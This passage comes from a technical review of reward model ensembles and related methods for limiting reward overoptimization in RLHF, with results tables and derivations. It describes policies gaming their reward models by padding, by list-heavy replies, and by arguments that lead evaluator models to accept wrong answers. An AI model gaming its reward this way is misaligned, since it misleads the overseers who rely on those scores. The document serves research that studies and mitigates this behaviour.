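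The researchers also tracked disagreement among the members during training, measured by the variance of their scores. When the policy maximized the mean, this variance nearly tripled on clean labels. On noisy labels, it started much higher and grew by a factor of about 2.5, compared with only about 20% growth under the variance penalty with λ = 0.1.

That last figure is unsurprising, since the reward penalized variance. The growth under the mean rule is better evidence, because that reward did not depend on variance. The policy moved toward responses on which the members disagreed, as it would if it were exploiting some members' mistakes, and those are the responses a variance penalty is meant to discourage.

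The main results were similar with 35% noise, and the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. Ensembles still helped with more training data and with larger proxies, even when the proxy was almost as large as the policy. Four-member ensembles did noticeably better than three-member ones, but a fifth member added little.

Most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well. A value that works in one setting may still fail in another, because the right λ depends on the units of the scores and, in the derivation by Hahami and colleagues, on the KL weight.

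### Averaging or pessimism

An ensemble could help even without risk aversion, because an average of five estimates is more accurate than one. When true quality and a single reward model's random error have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. Averaging five members with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth, which raises the real share to 1 / 1.2, or 83%. The improvement would be smaller if the members shared some of their errors, which *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found to be a serious problem.

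The mean rule makes it possible to separate the two effects. Coste and colleagues report how often each ensemble's final response had a higher gold score than the response from a single reward model, so 50% would mean no benefit. These are the results with noisy labels:

| Method and proxy size | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7M | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44M | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
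| Best-of-n, 1.3B | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7M | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 44M | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| PPO, 1.3B | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, most of the benefit came from averaging. With the two larger proxies, the mean rule achieved about 95% of the variance rule's advantage over a single model. Pessimism mattered more in PPO. With the smallest proxies, the mean rule was hardly better than a single model, while the variance rule won 59% of comparisons. With the largest, averaging accounted for about half of the variance rule's advantage.

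A likely reason is that best-of-n can only choose among responses sampled from the starting model, while PPO can keep training the model toward the responses that one ensemble member overrates most. Averaging the members' scores would limit this only in proportion to the number of members.

The PPO figures have standard deviations of 3 to 4 points, so the difference between 60.2% and 63.0% may be due to chance. The researchers also chose the best KL weight for each method in that row, which was 0.1 for the mean rule and 0.01 for the others, so the mean rule's result is partly due to a stronger penalty. A win rate measures how often a response is better, not by how much, so it would understate the value of avoiding a few terrible responses.

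### What a gold model cannot show about people

The gold model gives each response one fixed score. Reversing a quarter of its labels at random adds noise that is equally likely to affect an obvious choice and a close one. Human annotators, by contrast, disagree more about some pairs than others, for reasons such as length or a refusal. The experiment therefore cannot show whether an ensemble penalizes responses that people disagree about, or whether it should.

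Using real people also introduces errors that a simulation leaves out. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) compared human labels with synthetic ones generated from the games' true scores. It reports that people mislabel pairs and that what they reward can differ from the game's score. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, training succeeded with synthetic labels and failed with human ones.

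Overoptimization also occurs outside simulation. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), human labelers judged summaries from policies optimized to different degrees against a reward model. Light optimization improved the summaries, but as optimization continued, the reward model's predictions eventually became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

A gold model can also fail to penalize plain mistakes. Coste and colleagues print several policies' answers to a request for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained on a single reward model named the right airport but then kept repeating that it was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty avoided this repetition, a symptom of overoptimization that the gold model penalizes, but it wrongly placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city. The airport is roughly 14 miles south.

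### Several heads on one network

Five reward models take about five times as much compute to train and run as one. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) reduced the compute needed by giving one network three output layers, or heads, and using the lowest of their scores. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, each extra head adds only a few thousand.

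The heads all use the same features, computed by the shared network, so their scores for a response can differ only because they weigh those features differently. Training brings their scores closer together on responses like those in the data. Differences from their random starting weights can persist where the data provide little information, which is roughly where an ensemble's scores should differ. If the shared network doesn't represent a flaw at all, no head can detect it.

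The proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, the gold model had 6.7 billion, and the labels had 25% noise. A policy trained by PPO on a single reward model overoptimized. The three-headed model largely prevented this, and its gold scores were similar to those of three separate reward models. It needed one pass through the training data, while the separate models needed three. After a single pass, the full ensemble failed to prevent overoptimization. The study has no three-headed model that averages its scores, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from taking the minimum.

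Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared the mean of an ensemble's rewards with the mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation. They tested ensembles of three heads on a shared network, and a version in which each member also had its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable adjustments to the network. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies, which had 7 billion parameters. Ensembles beat single reward models in both best-of-n and PPO, and the adapters did somewhat better than heads alone. Subtracting the standard deviation term gave about the same results as using the mean alone. However, their best-of-n tests stopped at n = 200, where there is much less overoptimization to prevent.

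### Penalizing unfamiliar text directly

If overoptimization comes mainly from responses unlike the training data, a developer could try to detect those responses without measuring disagreement. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO).

In PPO, a second network called the critic predicts the final reward from a partly written response, and the policy learns to favor tokens (words or parts of words) that raise this prediction. BSPO changes what the critic learns. The reward model gets an additional output that estimates b, the probability of each next token in the responses it was trained on. The critic's target after a token is then

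the usual prediction of future reward, if b is above a threshold ε

a fixed value lower than any possible reward, otherwise

The main experiments set ε to 1 in 10,000. The policy learns to avoid tokens below this threshold, however highly the reward model scores the result, and the method does not change the targets for other tokens. A KL penalty, by contrast, discourages every departure from the starting model, including those the reward model could score accurately. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealized version of their method finds the best policy among those that use only supported tokens.

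The researchers first checked whether the proxy agreed with the gold model less often when responses contained unsupported tokens. In one PPO run, the two agreed on 75.9% of comparisons involving responses made entirely of supported tokens, and on 58.1% of those involving responses with unsupported tokens. Two more runs gave 71.6% against 62.3% and 74.8% against 59.0%. Responses with unsupported tokens also became more common as training went on.

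The main comparison used a 7-billion-parameter policy, an 8-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of three sizes. Most of the alternatives to BSPO overoptimized, including four-member ensembles with the minimum and variance rules. BSPO's gold score kept rising with all three proxies and ended highest. The ensembles apparently had no KL penalty, so their results are consistent with Coste and colleagues' finding that conservative ensemble rules alone did not prevent overoptimization in PPO.

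In a further test, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model directly on a public preference dataset and had GPT-4o compare the policies' responses with those of the starting model:

| Method | Win rate after 79 steps | Win rate after 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, single reward model | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO, minimum of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The minimum rule avoided most of the decline but produced little improvement. BSPO kept improving, at least over this short run.

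Its test for unfamiliarity is rather crude. A rare surname in a good answer may fall below the threshold, while a strange argument made of common words may pass. Setting ε at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million slowed improvement, probably because the first value blocks too many good tokens and the second lets through too many bad ones. The method's developers acknowledge that it also cannot correct the reward model's mistakes on familiar text.

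### Ensembles as a baseline

In 2026, two studies included both approaches as baselines for new methods, with less favorable results. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a policy with 500 million parameters and recorded the highest gold score that each method reached. PPO with one reward model gained 1.20 points over the starting policy, compared with 0.94 for an ensemble's mean, 1.00 for the variance rule and 0.96 for BSPO. Comparing peak scores puts cautious methods at a disadvantage, because their main purpose is to prevent the gold score from falling after its peak. The results are still evidence against the idea that these methods also raise the peak.

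*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) measured quality at the end of training. The table gives the share of responses that a gold model preferred to a human-written reference.

| Task and policy | Before training | Single reward model | Variance rule | BSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 40.4% |
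| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 50.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 63.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 31.3% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 43.8% |

The variance rule did worse than a single reward model on all four summarization tests and better on both instruction tests, which used the same dataset as Coste and colleagues did. On the instruction tests, the ensemble prevented harm but left the policies about where they had started. BSPO beat the single reward model in four of the six tests and lost badly in one. Several of these figures come from a single training run, so the smaller differences mean little.

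Part of the reason may be that Ono and colleagues built the ensemble from three smaller reward models so that its total size was similar to the single model's. Coste and colleagues compared five reward models with a single model the same size as each of the five. That comparison shows whether an ensemble beats one of its members, but a developer with a fixed budget needs to know whether it beats a single larger model. Size does not fully explain the result, though, because the ensemble still fell short with larger members in the test with the smallest Pythia policy.

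Ono and colleagues used the gold model to choose the settings for every method, much as Coste and colleagues used it to choose KL weights. A developer who has only human judgments to measure true reward cannot practically repeat this search for each new policy, and may well end up with worse settings than these experiments had.

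## Reward model ensembles tested on human preference data

Coste and colleagues combined five reward models that all began as the same pretrained network, and they used a neural network as the true reward. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues at Google changed both conditions in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained their reward models for conversation and summary quality on human judgments, and they built some of their ensembles from models with different pretraining.

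### Twenty-five reward models for each task

The researchers pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of web text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

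Members of a fine-tuning ensemble share one pretrained network, as in the simulated experiment, while each member of a pretraining ensemble starts from a different one. Pretraining ensembles take far more compute, but they were worth testing because Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had reported poor results from reward ensembles in 2022 and suspected that the shared pretrained network was the cause.

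The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, writing the next reply in a conversation with an assistant, and summarizing articles without contradicting them. For the first two, the reward models learned from pairwise human choices. For the third, they learned from pairs of texts labeled by whether one supports the other.

Two models, and no human raters, evaluated the resulting policies. The first was a larger T5 reward model, which predicted 79.5% of held-out choices between Reddit summaries, compared with 71.4% for the 3-billion-parameter models. On conversations, the figures were 71.5% and 69.2%. The larger model was trained on the same preference data as the models it was used to check, so it could share their errors. The second evaluator was PaLM 2 Large, a general language model that had not been trained on those data. It compared each response with one from the starting policy, in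 both orders, and the majority of 16 judgments decided the winner.

### Equal accuracy, different rewards

On held-out comparisons, the accuracies of the 25 reward models for each task had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point on both preference tasks. To test whether the models also gave similar scores to the responses that optimization favors, the researchers used one model to select the best of n responses and the others to score it.

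With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, a random Reddit summary scored 0.67 on average. The best of 64 summaries scored 2.88 on the model used to select it, 2.63 on models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 on models with different pretraining. The gain over a random summary was therefore 89% as large on models that shared the selecting model's pretraining and 76% as large on those that did not.

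These shares were about the same at n = 2 (90% and 76%). Independent, normally distributed errors would produce this pattern, in which a fixed fraction of the apparent gain is luck. Up to n = 64, the divergence means that the gain is smaller than it looks, but it does not imply that quality falls. Even 76% may be too high, since any error common to all the models counts as agreement.

Agreement did not increase with model size. Two 3-billion-parameter models with different pretraining picked the same summary out of 64 in 26% of cases, compared with 30% for the 220-million-parameter models.

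Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and compared how the reward models ranked them. The rankings became less similar as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty, and differed most between models with different pretraining. The researchers call the cause underspecification. The preference data determine how to score responses like those in the data, but the scores of unfamiliar responses depend largely on the random seeds. This is model uncertainty, the part of the problem that an ensemble can reduce.

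### A free constant for every prompt

Combining scores from different reward models requires a common zero point for each prompt. Bradley-Terry training does not set one, because adding any constant C(x) to all of a model's scores for prompt x leaves its predicted preferences unchanged.

Two models are enough to show the damage:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 2 | Response 1 |
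| Model B | 0 | 2 | Response 2 |
| Minimum of A and B | 0 | 2 | Response 2 |
| Model B with 10 added | 10 | 12 | Response 2 |
| Minimum of A and the new B | 3 | 2 | Response 1 |

Adding 10 to all of Model B's scores doesn't change its preferences, but it reverses the choice under the minimum rule. With three or more members, the median has the same weakness, because each member's constant affects which score is in the middle. The mean avoids this problem because a constant raises the mean of every response to the prompt equally. In this example, the mean favors response 2 by half a point with or without the added 10.

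A variance penalty also fails. With λ = 0.5, response 2 wins 2 to 0.375 before the change and loses −5.5 to 0.375 after it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split an ensemble's expected disagreement into a part from response-specific errors and a part from these offsets. The second part does not measure the members' uncertainty about the response.

The remedy in *Helping or Herding?* is an extra term in the training loss:

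loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

with η = 0.01. The first term depends only on the difference between the two scores and the second only on their sum. If each score can vary freely, the second term can therefore fix the constant without altering the predicted preferences. In the example, Model A's scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and Model B's become −1 and 1, whatever constants they started with. The minimum is then −1 for response 1 and −0.5 for response 2, so response 2 wins.

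This puts the zero point halfway between the two training responses. Each network has to generalize that zero point to new prompts, where the networks may still differ somewhat. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library lists the term as an option that is off by default. A developer who trains several reward models with the default settings and takes their minimum may be comparing arbitrary constants. The factual-consistency models avoid this problem because they learn from a label for each response.

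### Different pretraining helps more than different fine-tuning

For best-of-n, the researchers used 64 samples per Reddit post and 32 per conversation. The table gives the share of prompts on which the larger T5 judge scored the selected response higher than a response from the starting policy. All ensembles have five members.

| Reward model | Summaries, 220M | Summaries, 3B | Conversation, 220M | Conversation, 3B |
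|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 68.5% | 85.3% | 72.7% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 70.0% | 87.3% | 74.1% | 80.5% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 75.2% | 81.6% |
| Pretraining ensemble, median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 74.9% | 79.8% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 74.8% | 79.7% |
| Pretraining ensemble, minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 74.1% | 79.2% |

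Changing the pretraining seeds added between 1.1 and 2.7 points to the mean rule's win rate. The minimum beat a single model in every case, but for pretraining ensembles it was the worst of the four rules in three of the four columns. In the fourth, the smallest models on summaries, both cautious rules did slightly better than the mean. The researchers suggest that high variance is a bigger problem in that setting. When members are more reliable, taking the minimum prevents fewer errors and still discards four of the five scores.

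Afrin and Shihab also found little difference between the rules in a small test on math problems. When five reward models scored 32 answers per problem, choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer for 12 of 120 problems, while using the minimum score or an uncertainty penalty gave 13 each.

Reinforcement learning optimized more strongly against the ensembles. The next table shows the T5 judge's average score for Reddit summaries when the researchers cut the KL weight β from 0.03 to 0.01, which let the policy move further from its starting point.

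| Size of reward models | Single | Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | Pretraining ensemble, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | −0.46 to −1.78 | −0.46 to −1.31 | −0.34 to −0.82 |
| 770M | 1.51 to 1.43 | 1.66 to 1.56 | 1.85 to 2.04 |
| 3B | 1.59 to 1.73 | 2.09 to 2.36 | 2.00 to 2.37 |

The difference is clearest in the middle row, where, with the weaker penalty, quality fell for the single model and the fine-tuning ensemble but rose for the pretraining ensemble. With the smallest reward models, every method overoptimized, although the pretraining ensemble lost the least quality. No method overoptimized with the largest reward models, and the two kinds of ensemble ended with equal scores. Moving from 220 million to 770 million parameters helped far more than either kind of ensemble did. The next increase, to 3 billion, helped less, and a pretraining ensemble of 770-million-parameter models scored higher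 than a single 3-billion-parameter model.

Averaging can shrink the range of the rewards, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger, so policies trained with the same β can end up at different distances from the starting policy. But pretraining ensembles also did better when the researchers plotted the judge's score against KL divergence.

Subtracting the standard deviation did not consistently improve results in these runs. On conversations with β = 0.025 and the smallest reward models, it lowered the pretraining ensemble's score from 1.22 to 0.64 but raised the fine-tuning ensemble's from 0.04 to 0.24. The reported reinforcement learning results do not include the minimum.

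PaLM 2, which judged only policies trained or selected with the largest reward models, also rated ensembles above single models. For best-of-n on conversations, however, its ratings showed no significant difference between the kinds of ensemble. In reinforcement learning, its ratings showed more overoptimization than the T5 judge's did, and win rates fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Evidently, a judge trained on the same preference data as the proxy can miss part of the decline.

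### Flaws that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for behaviors the policies had learned in training. They compared policies trained on a pretraining ensemble's mean with policies trained on its individual members, all with 770 million parameters.

In conversation, about 50% of the policy's replies were lists after training on the ensemble, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and rejected replies in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Training for factual consistency instead produced short summaries that left out numbers, presumably because making fewer specific claims leaves fewer chances to be wrong. That shortcut may also explain why ensembles gave only small gains on this task.

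The members agreed on length, but only three of the five produced policies with a similar share of lists, so lists are a less clear case of unanimous error than the other habits. A more cautious rule than the mean might have used the other two members' scores to discourage lists, but the researchers tracked these habits only for the mean.

Cautious objectives can still reward an error when the reward models disagree slightly about it. Suppose that five reward models add 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1 points for every extra sentence in a summary that needs none. The minimum still rises by 0.9 points per sentence, and the mean minus the standard deviation rises by 0.93. A variance penalty would eventually discourage padding because it grows with the square of the number of extra sentences, but with λ = 0.5 the penalized score starts to fall only after 200 extra sentences.

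If every ensemble member makes exactly the same error, no penalty on disagreement can correct it. For example, if a response has true quality 0 and all five members score it 3, the mean and minimum are both 3 and the variance is zero. Afrin and Shihab prove the general case. If every member's score is the true quality q plus a shared error h, the scores are the same as they would be if the true quality were q + h and the members were right. Any rule that uses only the members' scores must therefore treat the two cases identically.

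Partly shared errors limit the value of adding members. If k members have errors of equal variance and average correlation ρ, their mean is as accurate as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

independent members. At ρ = 0.5, five members are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of members is worth more than two. In an audit of real reward models, four were worth about 1.5. That figure may be too low, since the audit used another learned model as its standard of quality, and random errors in the standard look just like errors that all the members share.

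### Why the simulation looked better

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n, and that they prevent it in PPO when combined with a small KL penalty. The best-of-n results of Eisenstein and colleagues do not conflict with this, because they stopped at 64 samples and saw no collapse for ensembles to prevent, while Coste and colleagues' simulation went up to 12,500. The two studies disagree about reinforcement learning, where Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of the smallest reward models overoptimized despite a KL penalty.

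The source of the labels probably explains much of the difference between the simulated and human-data results. The simulation added random label noise, which is as likely to favor a short answer as a long one and so averages out with more data. A mild human preference for longer summaries is systematic, so every reward model trained on those choices learns it. A simulation also hides any flaw that the gold model shares with the proxies.

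The training procedures differed too. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy to near convergence for each KL weight, while Coste and colleagues tracked the scores during training. A policy partway through a run may not yet have found the highest reward available at its distance from the starting model, so it tests the reward model less thoroughly. However, Eisenstein and colleagues did not report reinforcement learning results for the minimum rule, and they subtracted a standard deviation where Coste and colleagues subtracted a variance. Their study is strong evidence that averaging leaves shared flaws in place, but weaker evidence about the cautious rules.

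### What a growing ensemble converges to

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem on the limits of averaging reward models. Let r₁, …, r_n be reward models from independent runs of the same training procedure, and let r̄ be the average reward that infinitely many runs would give. As n grows, the true reward of the policy optimal for the ensemble's mean approaches that of the policy optimal for r̄, and the expected gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

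If the runs share no bias, r̄ equals the true reward and a large ensemble is nearly as good as a perfect reward model. If they do share a bias, the policy ends up optimal for the biased reward. Suppose a concise reply is truly worth 1 and a padded one 0, but reward models overrate the padded one by 2 points on average. Each model also makes an independent error on each reply, with a standard deviation of 1. A single reward model then scores the padded reply higher 76% of the time. The mean of five scores it higher 94% of the time, and the mean of 100 practically always, because averaging removes the independent errors that sometimes offset the shared bias.

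The theorem also helps explain the advantage of pretraining ensembles. If only the fine-tuning seed varies, r̄ keeps the peculiarities of the single pretrained network. Varying the pretraining seed as well averages these out, but leaves the biases that come from the preference data, the architecture and the kind of pretraining text.

The paper's proof covers only the unbiased case, but the same steps work with r̄ in place of the true reward. The guarantee is of little use for choosing an ensemble's size, because the constant in front of 1/√n can reach almost 5 billion when rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1. The paper contains no experiments with ensembles.

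Its theorem also does not cover the minimum, which behaves differently. As an ensemble grows, its minimum keeps falling toward the lowest score that any training run could give the response. The minimum of a larger ensemble can therefore catch a flaw that only a few runs penalize, though not one that every run rewards, and it will also reject more good responses.

### Mixing model families

Changing the random seed adds only modest variety, so a natural next step is to combine reward models built on different companies' networks, whose pretraining leaves lasting differences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma with identical preference data and settings. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama version ranked words about achievement and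 freedom higher than the Gemma version did, and words about love and relationships lower. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point.

But models with different values can still make the same mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of language models judge true and false claims, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

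The reason is partly arithmetic. If each model wrongly accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same one with probability

p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

If two reward models each have error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong on the same comparison is p² + ρp(1 − p). At p = 0.2, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces this probability from 9.8% to 8.2%. Better accuracy would reduce both terms if ρ stayed the same, but it may also raise ρ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

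Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve school math problems using a mixed ensemble of four evaluators. Three came from other model families, and the fourth was the policy itself. Each evaluator was asked whether the policy's answer was correct, and the reward was the average log probability they gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, much as it had with a single evaluator. The policy had found styles of argument that led most of the evaluators to accept wrong answers.

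The next experiment returned to a single evaluator, the policy itself, and showed it the correct answer for some of the prompts. When it saw answers for 10% of prompts, accuracy stayed stable through extended training, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The answers provided a check from outside the ensemble, which no combination of the evaluators' scores could do. Open-ended writing has no answer key, and the nearest equivalent is to keep collecting human judgments of the policy's latest responses.

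## How large the penalty for uncertainty should be

The coefficient of a variance penalty, λ, sets how much average reward a developer gives up for greater certainty. Outside a simulation, the developer has no gold reward model to help choose λ. Hahami and colleagues propose calculating it from the KL weight β, which the developer has to choose anyway. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, instead base the choice on the chance that training leaves a policy worse than it was before.

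### An adversary who pays to distort the scores

Let p be the distribution of one response's score r, such as the scores of ten equally weighted ensemble members. An imaginary adversary may replace p with another distribution Q, for example by giving more weight to the members with low scores. The adversary wants a low average but pays a price τ for each nat of KL divergence between Q and p. The response's effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

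effective reward = minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + τ · KL(Q ‖ p)

To find the minimum, define a version of p that is tilted toward low scores:

Q\*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/τ) / Z, where Z = E_p[exp(−r/τ)]

Taking logarithms gives r = −τ · log(Q\*(r)/p(r)) − τ · log Z. Putting this into the adversary's total gives

E_Q[r] + τ · KL(Q ‖ p) = τ · KL(Q ‖ Q\*) − τ · log Z

The last term doesn't depend on Q, and the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when Q is Q\*. The adversary therefore chooses Q\*, and the effective reward is

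−τ · log E_p[exp(−r/τ)]

This is the entropic risk measure. Hahami and colleagues set τ equal to β, which turns it into −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

They illustrate the formula with an ensemble in which eight of ten members score a suspect response highly and two do not. Suppose the eight give it 2 and the two give it −1, so the mean is 1.4 and the variance 1.44. At τ = 0.25, the adversary moves practically all the weight to the two low scores. Raising their share from 20% to 100% produces a KL divergence of log 5 = 1.61 nats. Multiplying this by τ adds 0.40 points, so the effective reward is −1 + 0.40 = −0.60.

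If the adversary is heavily penalized for distorting p, it leaves p unchanged and the effective reward is the mean. If the penalty is close to zero, it puts all the weight on the lowest score. The mean and minimum rules for ensembles are therefore the two limits of one formula. With k equally weighted members, the effective reward is at most τ · log k above the minimum.

The variance penalty appears when p is normal with mean μ and variance σ². In that case E_p[exp(−r/τ)] equals exp(−μ/τ + σ²/(2τ²)), so the effective reward is exactly

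μ − σ²/(2τ)

The adversary's best choice here is to shift the whole distribution down by σ²/τ, and the KL cost gives half of that back. For other distributions, the formula has further terms:

μ − σ²/(2τ) + κ₃/(6τ²) − …

where κ₃ is the average cubed distance from the mean. It is negative when the bad scores lie farther from the mean than the good ones do, as in the ten-member example. The table compares the exact value for that example with the Gaussian formula, which stops after the variance.

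| Price τ | Exact effective reward | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −1.48 |
| 0.01 | −0.98 | −70.6 |

The Gaussian formula is accurate when τ is large but somewhat too lenient at 1 and 0.5, where it does not capture how far below the mean the two bad scores lie. When τ is below about 0.3, it gives a value lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues correctly object that no reweighting of the ensemble could justify such a value, but ten members are only a sample, and the response could be worse than all of their scores indicate. That possibility does not justify a value of −70.6. The formula gives this value because a normal distribution has no lowest score, so an adversary who faces only a small penalty for distorting it can push the average down without limit.

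### Why the Bayesian version rewards uncertainty

The same paper derives a second effective reward without an adversary, and the sign of the uncertainty term is reversed. The optimal policy under a KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r/β). This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the probability that the response is "optimal". (The scores have to be shifted so that the highest possible one is 0, which keeps this probability at or below 1.) When r is uncertain, Bayes' rule averages the probability over p, and the effective reward becomes

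β · log E_p[exp(r/β)]

For a normal distribution this equals μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty raises the reward. Because the exponential curve bends upward, a chance of a very high score adds more to the average than an equal chance of a very low score removes. In the ten-member example with β = 0.25, the effective reward is 1.94, almost as high as the best score. A policy trained on this reward would learn to produce responses on which reward models disagree, which are often the ones that overoptimization exploits.

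Uncertainty alone does not justify either a bonus or a penalty. A developer who trusts p and wants the highest average score should use the mean, because the training objective is linear in r, and averaging it over p replaces r with μ and changes nothing else. The optimistic version adds the assumption that exp(r/β) is a probability of being optimal, and the pessimistic version adds the adversary.

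The adversary's pessimism about average quality is justified only if there is reason to distrust p itself. The common argument is that optimization picks out overestimated responses, but choosing high means would cause no systematic disappointment if responses with a mean score of 1.4 really were worth 1.4 on average, however the policy found them. There are good reasons to distrust an ensemble on unfamiliar text, but the right amount of pessimism then depends on how wrong the ensemble is, which β does not measure.

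The argument changes when p describes people. If the ten scores come from ten annotators, the adversary shifts weight toward the two who dislike the response, and τ sets how much their objections count. A developer could believe all ten scores and still want a low τ out of concern for the minority. The τ that suits this purpose need not suit an ensemble of fallible reward models, and neither value need equal β.

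### A coefficient of 50

Setting τ equal to β gives a variance coefficient of λ = 1/(2β). One clear advantage of this rule over a fixed λ is that the penalty scales correctly when the units of the scores change. Doubling every score and β leaves the optimal policy unchanged under an ordinary KL penalty. It also doubles μ − σ²/(2β), so the ranking of responses stays the same.

The rule prescribes a coefficient 100 to 500 times as large as the values that worked for Coste and colleagues. Their cautious ensembles avoided overoptimization in PPO training with a KL weight of 0.01, for which the rule prescribes λ = 50. For PPO, they give λ = 0.1 for the runs in which they tracked disagreement among the members, and label the results in their tables of win rates 0.5. Their best-of-n experiments also used 0.5. If five members' scores for a response have a standard deviation of 0.2, and so a variance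 of 0.04, a coefficient of 0.5 subtracts 0.02 points and a coefficient of 50 subtracts 2 points.

This is evidence against the Gaussian formula but not necessarily against the adversary. At β = 0.01, the exact effective reward of a five-member ensemble is at most 0.01 × log 5 = 0.016 points above the lowest score, which makes it practically the same as the minimum rule. The minimum rule also prevented overoptimization at this KL weight in the experiments of Coste and colleagues, so the exact formula would probably have worked there too.

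Nevertheless, Hahami and colleagues recommend the Gaussian formula as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores reveals little about a distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance is hard to estimate. For k normally distributed scores, its relative standard error is

√(2/(k − 1))

or 71% with five members. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 200 members.

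A large coefficient multiplies this error. If the true variance is 0.1, a coefficient of 50 makes the average penalty 5 points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. The standard error of the five-member mean is only 0.14 points, so the ranking of similar responses would depend mostly on chance differences in their estimated variances. With λ = 0.5, the penalty's error is only 0.035 points, which is harmless. The exact formula is also biased, since a small ensemble may contain no low score, which makes the effective reward too high. But the effective reward always lies between the lowest score and the mean, so no estimate of the variance can produce a penalty of 70 points.

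Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for a badly calibrated variance. This would explain why a λ of 0.5 worked in place of 50 only if the ensemble's variance were 100 times too large. But ensembles are known to underestimate variance, because members that share errors agree too much, and a variance that is too small calls for a larger λ.

A simpler explanation is that τ and β should not be equal, since β limits how far the policy moves from its starting model and τ expresses distrust of the scores. The researchers acknowledge this, say they equate the two for simplicity, and mention τ = cβ as the general case. At β = 0.01, a λ of 0.5 corresponds to c = 100 and a λ of 0.1 to c = 500. Because c has no units, a value found with one reward model might carry over to another better than a value of λ. The paper contains no experiments, so this remains to be tested.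 The rule also does not apply to best-of-n, which has no β.

### The chance of ending up worse

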